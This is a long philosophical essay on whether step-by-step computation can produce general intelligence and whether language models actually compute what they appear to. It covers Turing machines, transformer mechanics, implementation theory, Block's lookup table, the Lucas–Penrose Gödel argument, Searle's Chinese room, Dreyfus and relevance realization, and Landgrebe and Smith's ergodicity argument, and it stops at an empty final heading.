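# Can step-by-step computation produce general intelligence, and do language models compute what they appear to compute?

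## What it means to compute an answer

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could solve new problems across many domains at least as well as a person can. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a digital computer, which only follows a procedure step by step, could be such a machine. A narrower disagreement is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models correctly answer many questions that a person would have to work out, but it is hard to tell from the answers alone whether the models work them out too or rely on recall and approximation. Both disagreements depend on what it takes to compute something.

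### Procedures and the machines that follow them

A procedure, or algorithm, is a finite list of exact steps that someone could carry out mechanically. Long multiplication is one. Logicians call such methods "effective", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for them. The instructions must be exact and finite in number, they must produce the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, a person must be able to follow them with only paper and pencil, and following them must take no insight or ingenuity. The entry describes this list as lacking rigour because it leaves "insight" unexplained.

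In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the British mathematician Alan Turing gave an exact definition of computation. He began with a person calculating on paper and kept only the essentials. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each of which can hold one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its condition and the scanned symbol together determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example uses four conditions to print 0 1 0 1 and so on forever. It prints 0 and moves right, moves right again over a blank square, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right once more and starts over.

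The rules of any Turing machine can be written as a string of symbols. Turing showed how to build one machine, called the universal machine, that reads this string from its tape and does whatever the described machine would do. This is why one laptop can run any program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* adds that a laptop, unlike Turing's tape, can run out of memory.

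Alonzo Church, an American logician, published an equivalent definition in the same year, using a quite different formalism. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which an effective, or mechanical, method exists. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because the idea of an effective method is informal. The main evidence for it is that several independent attempts to define the idea exactly all arrived at the same set of functions.

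The Church-Turing thesis is narrower than people often assume. It doesn't imply that Turing machines can compute everything. They cannot compute most functions, because there are only as many machines as whole numbers and vastly more functions. The thesis is also about what a human clerk could do by rote. It leaves open whether a brain does anything that a Turing machine cannot, so it doesn't establish on its own whether a computer could think.

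### How a language model produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Software first splits the input text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions to each list, and another step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Each run through the layers is called a single pass and yields one token. The numbers that govern each layer, called weights, are set during training, when an optimiser repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts the next token of existing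 text well.

A language model uses the same number of layers to compute each token, whether the question is 2 × 3 or 347 × 268, so it gets more steps only by producing more tokens. A chain of thought is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer and then uses as input. Turing's machine uses its tape in the same way, for what he called "rough notes". Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a good result.

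A model can also call a tool. It writes a request in an agreed format, and the software around it recognises the request, runs a calculator or some other program, and puts the result into the text. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) cites Murray Shanahan's distinction between a language model and the larger system that embeds it, but mostly sets it aside. The distinction matters when a model uses tools, because the system may compute things that the model does not.

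### Three questions that people run together

Could any digital program be generally intelligent? Could a transformer, with some setting of its weights, perform the computations that general intelligence requires? Does a particular trained model perform them?

A language model runs as a digital program. Each pass is arithmetic on finite-precision numbers, which a universal Turing machine could reproduce, though very slowly. An argument that no program can be generally intelligent therefore applies to language models too. A limit on transformers would not apply to other kinds of program, and one model's failure would not show that a transformer with different weights would also fail. But a single generally intelligent transformer would show that both transformers and programs can be generally intelligent.

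John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols he doesn't understand, is an argument about all programs. Theorems that place a single transformer pass in TC0, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, cover only what a transformer can do without a chain of thought. They concern expressivity, which is what a design can compute with some setting of its weights. Training on realistic data may never find that setting, so learnability is a separate question.

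Rapaport, writing about programs in general, holds that artificial intelligence has already partly succeeded, since many aspects of cognition have proved computable. In his view, it will fall short of complete success only if someone can show that some essential aspect is not computable, and nobody has produced a generally accepted argument for that. The lack of such an argument doesn't prove that all of cognition is computable, and Rapaport himself grants that "cognition" is too vague for "is cognition computable?" to have a yes-or-no answer.

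### Five ways to reach 92,996

Suppose someone asks a language model for 347 × 268 and it correctly answers 92,996. It could have recalled the answer, because there are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers and a large model could in principle store every product. A model that relies on recall should do well on products that are common in its training text and badly on those that never appear there. Its accuracy should also fall sharply as the numbers grow, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to store.

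Heuristics would get a model part of the way to the product. Rounding gives 350 × 270 = 94,500, which fixes the rough size, and 7 × 8 = 56 fixes the last digit as 6. A model that combined such rules might print 93,476. Errors like this, with the right length and last digit but wrong digits in the middle, show that the model used heuristics. Such a model is still computing. Rapaport notes that a heuristic for one problem is an algorithm for a different, related problem whose solution is good enough. The model computes some function that agrees with multiplication on some inputs, and the question is which function.

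A third possibility is that the layers carry out a real multiplication algorithm in a single pass, with partial products and carries held as internal numbers. This is hard because the model prints the leading digits first, while carries move from right to left. For example, 347 × 268 is 92,996 and 348 × 268 is 93,264, so adding one to the last digit of 347 changes the first two digits of the answer from 92 to 93. High accuracy on new pairs of numbers would be some evidence for an internal algorithm. Better evidence would be finding the internal number that represents a partial product, changing it, and seeing the answer shift by the matching amount. Researchers have looked for circuits of this sort for addition.

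The model can also write out the long multiplication for 347 × 268: 347 × 8 = 2,776, 347 × 60 = 20,820, 347 × 200 = 69,400, and then the sum. An experimenter can change 20,820 to 20,920 in the text and let the model continue. If the model adds the written lines, the total should be 93,096. If it still prints 92,996, either it corrected the error or it didn't use the written lines to produce the answer.

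Finally, the model may call a calculator. The call will appear in the log, and if someone rigs the calculator to return 92,997, a model that depends on it will give the same wrong answer. The calculator does the multiplication, while the model has to determine that a product is needed, pass on the right numbers and copy the result.

A model could also mix these methods, for example by recalling small products and writing out the steps for large ones. A correct answer of 92,996 could come from any one of the methods or from a mixture.

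### When a physical system carries out a procedure

Most of those tests change an input or an intermediate result and check whether the rest changes as the procedure requires. Philosophers arrived at a similar requirement while trying to explain why a rock is not a computer.

The simplest account, which goes back to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam in the 1960s, is that a physical system carries out a computation if someone can map its physical states onto the computation's states so that changes in one match changes in the other. This definition counts far too many things as computing. The encyclopedia's entry on physical computation gives the example of a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun. If we map its first and third temperatures to 0 and its second and fourth to 1, then by this definition the rock has computed 0101, the start of Turing's own example.

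Putnam later turned this looseness into an argument against computational theories of mind, which Chalmers (1996) reconstructs in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, so its history from 12:00 to 12:07 divides into seven distinct one-minute stages. If we call the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered ones B, the object has run a machine that alternates between A and B. The same relabelling works for any finite-state automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states and no tape) that takes no input. Searle similarly claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, the statement "this model multiplies" is empty, because a wall also multiplies under some interpretation.

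Chalmers replies that Putnam has matched only a trace, the record of one run. If a procedure's rules say that state A leads to state B, a system carrying it out must be one that would go to B whenever it was in A, however it got there. This must hold for every transition in the rules, including those that never come up. Someone could label the states of a wall with the steps of 347 × 268, but the wall would have behaved the same way if the problem had been 348 × 268.

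Chalmers then objects to his own reply. A rock with one part that ticks reliably, like a clock, and another that stays where someone sets it, like a dial, satisfies the stronger condition for every automaton without input. The condition is harder to satisfy for automata with input, but a system with a dial, a record of all its inputs and the right outputs still satisfies it. Such a system that always prints 0 would then count as running a program that tests each number for primality and prints 0 whatever the result.

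Chalmers fixes this by describing a computation's state as a set of parts. Each part must correspond to its own region of the physical system and change as the rules require, given the states of the others. A fake implementation then has to store a record of every part inside every other part. With three parts, it triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so no physically realistic wall qualifies. Chalmers admits that such fakes remain logically possible, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict even for ordinary computers, which move data around in memory. The requirement looks stricter still for neural networks, where one group of units often carries several quantities at once.

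In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that every open system implements the trace of a given automaton's run over a finite stretch of time. Chalmers had more or less granted that. They still disagree about whether transitions that never happen can make any difference. It is reasonable to doubt that they matter for conscious experience, but not that they matter for arithmetic, because saying that a model can multiply means making a claim about products nobody has asked it for yet.

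The mechanistic account of computation is a rival to the purely causal account and handles mistakes better. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing symbols or other variables according to rules. Under this account, a calculator with a faulty chip that prints 92,986 has miscalculated, whereas under a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function. For calculators, the mechanistic verdict is plainly the sensible one. It is less clear whether a trained network that gets the middle digits wrong has miscalculated, because no engineer designed its internal parts for a purpose. The network may be multiplying badly, or it may be carrying out a different procedure well.

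### Block's lookup table

A complete table of three-digit products gives the right output for every input in its range. But it lacks the inner structure of multiplication, since it gives each product without carrying any digits. The philosopher Ned Block based an argument on a much larger table of this kind, which contains conversations instead of products.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, considers the huge but finite number of exchanges that two people could type in an hour. He imagines a team of programmers listing all the exchanges in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. It repeats this for each new sentence, matching the whole conversation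 so far. The machine would converse sensibly for the full hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers came up with every clever remark. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. In his view, a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own.

The natural retort is that no such table could exist. Block works out the size himself, from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour holds about 100, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. His answer is that he needs only logical possibility, because his target is a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. As a reply to that claim it works. (He also speculates about infinitely divisible matter and electron-sized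 scribes, which adds little.)

The retort is a strong one for judging actual machines, though. A language model is a finite file that fits on ordinary hardware, so if it can handle open-ended conversation, it can't be using a complete table. It must be compressing somehow, and the compression might be a general method or a collection of shortcuts. Block also considered the second possibility, and suggests that a hybrid of a modest store of conversations and some tricks might do as well as most people in such a test, since most people get bored and stop paying attention. The retort fails for a narrow test, because a complete table of 810,000 products fits on a cheap memory card.

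### What counts as general intelligence

Whether a machine counts as intelligent also depends on the definition of intelligence, and several are in use. One defines it as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever comes up in conversation, which is the view Block set out to refute. Rapaport points out that the result under this definition varies with the judge. Ordinary users who chat with a language model often consider it intelligent, while an expert who probes for missing abilities does not.

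Another definition counts a system as generally intelligent if it does most intellectual jobs as well as the people who now do them. The method doesn't matter, so a model can use a calculator to multiply, just as an accountant can. A third defines intelligence as how quickly a system learns skills that neither its training nor its designers prepared it for. Remembered answers don't count under this definition, so tests have to use problems that are new to the system. Finally, some definitions, such as Block's, make the right kind of internal process part of intelligence, though Block says he cannot specify what kind that is. Anyone who adopts his view needs evidence about how a model works internally, and could accept that a model does every job in the economy while still denying that it is intelligent.

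## Philosophical arguments that no program could be intelligent

John Searle meant his Chinese room to show that a computer could behave perfectly and still understand nothing. Two other well-known arguments are for a bolder claim, that people do things no program could do. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose based one on a theorem about arithmetic, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based the other on the everyday skill of noticing what matters.

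### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, together with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers is incomplete, meaning that it cannot prove some true statements about numbers.

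Gödel proved this by constructing such a statement. He assigned numbers to a system's formulas and proofs, so that claims about what the system can prove become claims about numbers. He then built a sentence, called the system's Gödel sentence, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system proved that sentence, it could also prove, by checking the proof, that the sentence has one, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its Gödel sentence. Since this is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.

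Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. If we write these down as rules and axioms, we get a formal system, and everything the machine can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as true.
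3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person's mind is not that machine.
5. This works against any machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

Giving the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom produces a different machine, which has a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine with a routine that adds Gödel sentences endlessly is incomplete. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, and that another machine could always supply the answer. Lucas accepts this but thinks it is irrelevant. He compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one machine and stick to it. Lucas then needs only one difference between that machine and a mind, and he admits that the one he has found is rather trivial.

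Lucas's argument is much less of a threat to artificial intelligence than its conclusion suggests. Lucas grants that people could build a machine to simulate any given piece of mind-like behaviour. He denies only that one machine could simulate every piece, much as every number has a larger one although no number is larger than all the rest. So even if all five steps of the argument hold, there is no particular task that every machine must fail. Boyer objected in 1983 that everything one person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could print all of it, as Block's conversation machine does for an hour of talk. Lucas replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, that the question is what a living person could still do. That may be right about minds, but it makes little practical difference to someone who wants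 a machine to do a mathematician's job.

In any case, the argument fails at step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine with ordinary arithmetic can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs. Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the paper came out.

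People may have good grounds for believing that a simple system is consistent. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of elementary number theory with methods from outside it, though, as Lucas noted, this raises the question of whether those methods are consistent. It is much less clear how people could prove the consistency of their own minds from the outside. Paul Benacerraf, another American philosopher, added in 1967 that nobody can write down a system's Gödel sentence without a solid grasp of how the system works. If a human mind follows a procedure, that procedure may be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help write the sentence out, but that would not show that the system was consistent. Benacerraf concluded that either no formal system matches what people can do in arithmetic,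 or one does and people cannot comprehend its specification, in which case they could be machines but unable to find out which ones.

Lucas replies that people may reasonably assert their own consistency, since they have to assume it to think at all. But having to assume something doesn't make it true. Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can't point to a sentence it fails to prove. Lucas answers that people contradict themselves by mistake, take one of the statements back when they notice, and don't go on to assert whatever they like. This describes most people fairly, but it doesn't show that their considered beliefs are consistent. Lucas himself brings up naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned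 out to be inconsistent.

Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, thought Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, though anyone else can see that it is true. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else has a different kind of mind from Lucas.

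### Penrose's version and his physics

Penrose defended an argument similar to Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using a related theorem of Turing's. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which looks back on his earlier paper, agrees that Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more directly to machines. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new version that seems to avoid Benacerraf's objection, because the mathematician never has to examine the system that describes her.

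The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument from Gödel's theorem roughly as follows. A mathematician supposes that some formal system F captures her powers of reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound. Adding to F the statement that F captures her reasoning gives a larger system, F′, which is also sound if her supposition is true. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But if F captures her reasoning, so does F′, which means she both can and cannot establish that sentence. The supposition must therefore be false, whatever system F is.

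This version depends on the claim that she knows her reasoning is sound. Chalmers argues that this claim by itself leads to a contradiction. If so, the contradiction Penrose derives gives no reason to reject the supposition that she is a machine. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed to the history of mathematics, where Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, contained an error that nobody found until 1890. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable and that only the results mathematicians regard as "unassailable" need to be sound, but McDermott found that term too vague to save the argument. Many competent mathematicians would presumably have called Kempe's proof unassailable during those eleven years. The logician Solomon Feferman also found technical mistakes in Penrose's handling of Gödel's theorem, and Penrose published a response.

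In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility. He may have, but his theorem doesn't exclude it. If some problems are beyond all human mathematicians, a machine could match those mathematicians while failing at the same problems.

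Penrose argued that if mathematical understanding is not computable and comes from the brain, then something in the brain must do what no Turing machine can. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't exclude this, since it concerns what a person can calculate by rote. But a computer can simulate most known physical processes, given enough time, and even a quantum computer can compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. Penrose therefore proposed new physics, in which quantum states collapse in a non-computable way connected with gravity. He also proposed that the brain uses this collapse in its microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

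Klein objected that quantum effects in neural activity would be hard to find because the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy. He added that Penrose never identified a change to a synapse that only quantum processes could make. Chalmers complained that it is no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness than why computation should. Penrose offered some support for his view of consciousness that doesn't depend on the Gödel argument, but without that argument there is little reason to think that the brain's physics is non-computable. If he were right, a digital program could never fully reproduce a mathematician's mind, but a device that used the same physics as the brain might.

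Lucas similarly allows that a very complicated artificial system might one day answer its own Gödel question and have a mind of its own. He would refuse to call it a machine, because its behaviour would no longer follow from the workings of its parts. At that point, as he nearly says himself, the dispute is more about what counts as a machine than about mathematics.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, took as his example a group of programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story never mentions it. Searle uses the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such a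 story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He argues against it like this:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some symbols to others. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes.
2. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to produce answers. With practice and good rules, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker.
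3. The man still does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

In the second step Searle grants the room perfect behaviour, so his argument doesn't limit what a computer can do, only what we can say it understands. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial brain might think if it had the right causal powers. He objects to the idea that a program could be enough by itself to produce thought. A program works on the shapes of symbols, whatever they stand for, so in his phrase it has "a syntax but no semantics". If general intelligence means doing most intellectual jobs as well as people do, Searle could accept that a computer had it while denying that the computer understood anything.

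The best answer is the systems reply, which is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. That system includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stacks of symbols as well as the man. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises everything and does the calculations in his head. The man then contains the entire system but still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

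That conclusion doesn't follow. The man is acting as a universal machine, and what is true of a machine need not be true of the program it runs. Suppose the rules he memorised were for playing chess, in a notation he didn't recognise. He could beat strong players without knowing that he was playing a game, and his ignorance wouldn't be evidence of how good or bad the chess was. In the same way, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the program he carries out amounts to understanding.

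Searle also argues that the part of the man that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He says the systems reply begs the question, because the only ground it offers for attributing understanding to the system is that the system gives the right answers. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to have proved that the system understands. But Searle set out to prove that it doesn't, and for that he relies on what the man knows. He also warns that if running a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since we can describe it as processing information. This relies on the loose notion of computation under which a wall runs WordStar. By Chalmers's stricter test, a stomach doesn't run a Chinese-speaking program, because it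 wouldn't give different answers to different questions.

According to the robot reply, the computer would understand if it controlled a body with a camera and limbs. Searle correctly notes that this abandons strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal connections with the world as well as on a program. He then imagines the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he knows none of this and only follows the rules. This response has the same weakness as before, because the robot might understand even though the man doesn't.

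Others suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. If that program doesn't understand Chinese, they argued, neither does the speaker. In reply, Searle imagines the man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. The pipes produce the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argues that, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, the simulation copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

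A simulated rainstorm produces no water, but a simulated adding machine produces correct sums, so the comparison with rain is persuasive only if understanding is more like rain than like addition. Searle would answer that even a real adding machine doesn't understand its numerals, so the arithmetic is in the minds of its users. He thinks understanding is a biological product like milk, and that its dependence on brain chemistry is an empirical matter. But he never identifies the properties of neurons that produce understanding and that the water pipes would lack. It isn't obvious how either water pipes or a mass of cells could understand a story.

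Searle's position is consistent, but no test of what a machine can do could count against it. He agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a formal program explained all its behaviour. When critics asked how he knows that other people understand anything, he replied that he was asking what understanding is, not how we detect it in others.

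### Rules that need further rules

Dreyfus, who taught at the same university as Searle, thought that programs would fail at things people do easily. His best-known book, *What Computers Can't Do*, came out in 1972, when most researchers in artificial intelligence were trying to write down human knowledge as facts and rules. His argument about relevance runs roughly as follows:

1. To act sensibly, a person has to pick out the few things that matter in a situation from indefinitely many that don't.
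2. A rule for doing this works only in suitable circumstances, and which circumstances are suitable depends on the situation.
3. A program would therefore need a second rule for when to use the first, a third for when to use the second, and so on without end.
4. People do act sensibly, so they cannot be relying on rules all the way down. A program has nothing else to rely on, so it cannot do what they do.

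Schank's hamburger story shows the difficulty. A programmer might write a rule that customers who leave without paying have not eaten. The rule is right about the man with the burned hamburger but wrong about a man who runs out halfway through his meal because of a fire alarm. The programmer can add an exception for fire alarms, and then one for drills that everybody ignores, but there will always be another case. This is a strong criticism of hand-written rules for common sense.

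The regress argument is much weaker against programs in general, because the regress only starts if using a rule always means consulting another rule. At the lowest level of a computer, a chip adds two numbers because of how its circuits work, without consulting a rule about when to add. Any sensitivity to context that a neural network acquires in training is spread across its weights, not stored as a list of rules about everyday situations. The computer still follows exact rules when it multiplies and adds the numbers, but these are rules of arithmetic and need no exceptions for unusual circumstances. Dreyfus came to accept that networks avoid this regress, but he continued to doubt that a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from its examples as people do.

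### Relevance in systems that learn

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues extend the argument to all algorithms, including those that learn. They contrast small worlds, in which someone has defined every problem beforehand, with the large world that organisms live in. In the large world, cues are scarce and ambiguous, and nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem, a process they call relevance realization.

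A computer scientist might suggest that heuristics can pick out what is relevant, because they let a system ignore most of what is going on. Jaeger and colleagues answer that a system can only choose a suitable heuristic if it has already recognised what sort of problem it faces. Another suggestion is to treat the choice of what to attend to as an optimisation problem. But someone or something has to define the set of options that an optimiser searches. If another optimiser does it, that one needs a set of options too, and the regress again has no end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization cannot be an algorithmic process, and that an algorithm always works within a frame that a programmer has supplied. They say this holds even for unsupervised machine learning, where the frame may be indirect and implicit and allow a wide range of targets.

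Jaeger and colleagues also argue that a living cell has goals of its own because it must constantly produce and repair its own parts to stay alive, and that things can therefore be good or bad for it. For example, a bacterium that meets a nutrient and a toxin in the same place can be helped or harmed depending on which way it swims. An algorithm pursues only the targets that people give it, so in their view it never faces the problem of relevance.

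The bacterium also gives the best reason to doubt the regress. It inherited its responses to chemicals from ancestors that survived, while bacteria that responded badly died out, so it doesn't have to work out from first principles which chemicals matter. Jaeger and colleagues accept something close to this when they write that evolution, through past successes and failures, may have fixed how an organism sorts what is good for it from what is bad. If an inherited structure can stop the regress in a bacterium, it is hard to see why one produced by training could not stop it in a network. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that a person chose the network's training target, whereas the bacterium's goal of staying alive is its own. But getting its goals from outside doesn't mean a system must be worse at noticing what is relevant to them.

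A fixed input format is not much of an obstacle either. A digital camera has a fixed number of pixels, each with a fixed range of values, yet it can photograph objects that nobody had thought of when engineers designed it. Similarly, the designer of a learning system has to specify the input format, but not the features that the system may learn to detect in the input.

There is also a gap in the reasoning that Benacerraf would have recognised. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no limited being could construct a complete formal theory of relevance, and they support this with an analogy to Gödel's theorem. They may well be right. But a brain could follow a procedure that no human is able to write down or understand, and the same is true of a trained network, whose weights nobody composed line by line. That people cannot state a theory of relevance doesn't show that no algorithm can judge it.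 (Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue at greater length that mathematical models cannot capture systems as complex as the mind.)

It is less clear whether the argument limits what machines can do. Jaeger and colleagues make a claim about performance when they write that algorithms cannot solve problems that nobody has precoded, explicitly or implicitly. But they also grant that an algorithm can partly simulate or mimic relevance realization, and insist only that it can never capture the whole process. Like Lucas's concession about pieces of mind-like behaviour, this leaves open how good the imitation could become. If a machine could, by imitation, turn a vaguely described difficulty into a workable research problem, their remaining objection would be that it had no goals of its own. If there is a limit on performance, machines should fail at exactly that sort of task.

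## Claimed proofs that general intelligence cannot be built or learned

An impossibility theorem shows that nobody can solve a certain problem as stated. The best-known one in computing shows that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to predict correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Some researchers claim results of this kind about artificial general intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that nobody can build it because no mathematics can capture human intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that human thinking is a form of computation, but claims that no method could learn it from examples in a realistic amount of time.

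### Intelligence as a system that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, first made their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that a computer runs algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what this system does, and that faster hardware wouldn't help because it wouldn't supply the missing model.

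Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on one another, it never settles into equilibrium, it behaves differently in different contexts, and it has no fixed set of possible states. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of their book, Rapaport (2023) objects that this comes close to making their conclusion true by definition, since the book describes complex systems as ones that no model can predict reliably enough for use in technology. If that is what the term means, Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that intelligence can only come from such a system. Rapaport also notes that the experts they cite on complex systems describe them as algorithmic.

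### Ergodicity and a losing bet

The formal part of the argument is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at the same moment. Rolling dice is ergodic, because a million rolls of one die and one roll each of a million dice both average about 3.5. For an ergodic process with value X(t) at time t, the average over a period T, (1/T)∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt, approaches the average over all cases, E[X], as T grows.

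Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly stakes all her money on a coin toss. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, a loss of about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

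The two averages soon differ widely. If everyone starts with $100, the average across players after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and the luckiest 1% hold nearly all the money.

### From the bet to training data

A learning program adjusts its settings until its average error on the training examples is small. With enough examples, and suitable limits on what the program can learn, this average will be close to the expected error on new cases. This holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that each kind of case is as common among them as it was in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the situations a machine meets in use never come from the distribution it learned from. If so, good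 results in training and testing would not guarantee good results later. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can adequately sample human intelligence.

But a process can be non-ergodic without changing its distribution. Suppose each person in a crowd receives a coin with either two heads or two tails, chosen at random, and tosses it forever. This process isn't ergodic, because each person sees only heads or only tails, while about half of the tosses across the crowd are heads. Yet anyone who sees one toss can predict all of that person's later tosses. The losing bet is easy to learn too, since anyone who records how one player's wealth changes will soon know both multipliers and the odds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the bet is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think are less regular. Their argument then depends on real systems lacking that regularity, and non-ergodicity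 doesn't imply that they do.

With or without ergodicity, the world changes and future situations will differ from past ones. That rules out a guarantee of success, but it doesn't make failure certain. A doctor who trained before a new disease appeared may not treat it well, though what she knows about other infections will probably help. Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long paragraph that a user types is a new sequence, and language models respond sensibly to many of them. If they mean sequences that are new in some deeper way, the claim needs testing. Much of their essay is about flaws in existing tests, but they concede that these flaws don't show that machines lack general intelligence, let alone that they must lack it.

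People also have to learn about a changing world from its past. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they believe a physical system does this. A non-ergodic environment therefore can't be enough to rule out intelligence. That leaves their claim that nobody can model the brain.

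### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

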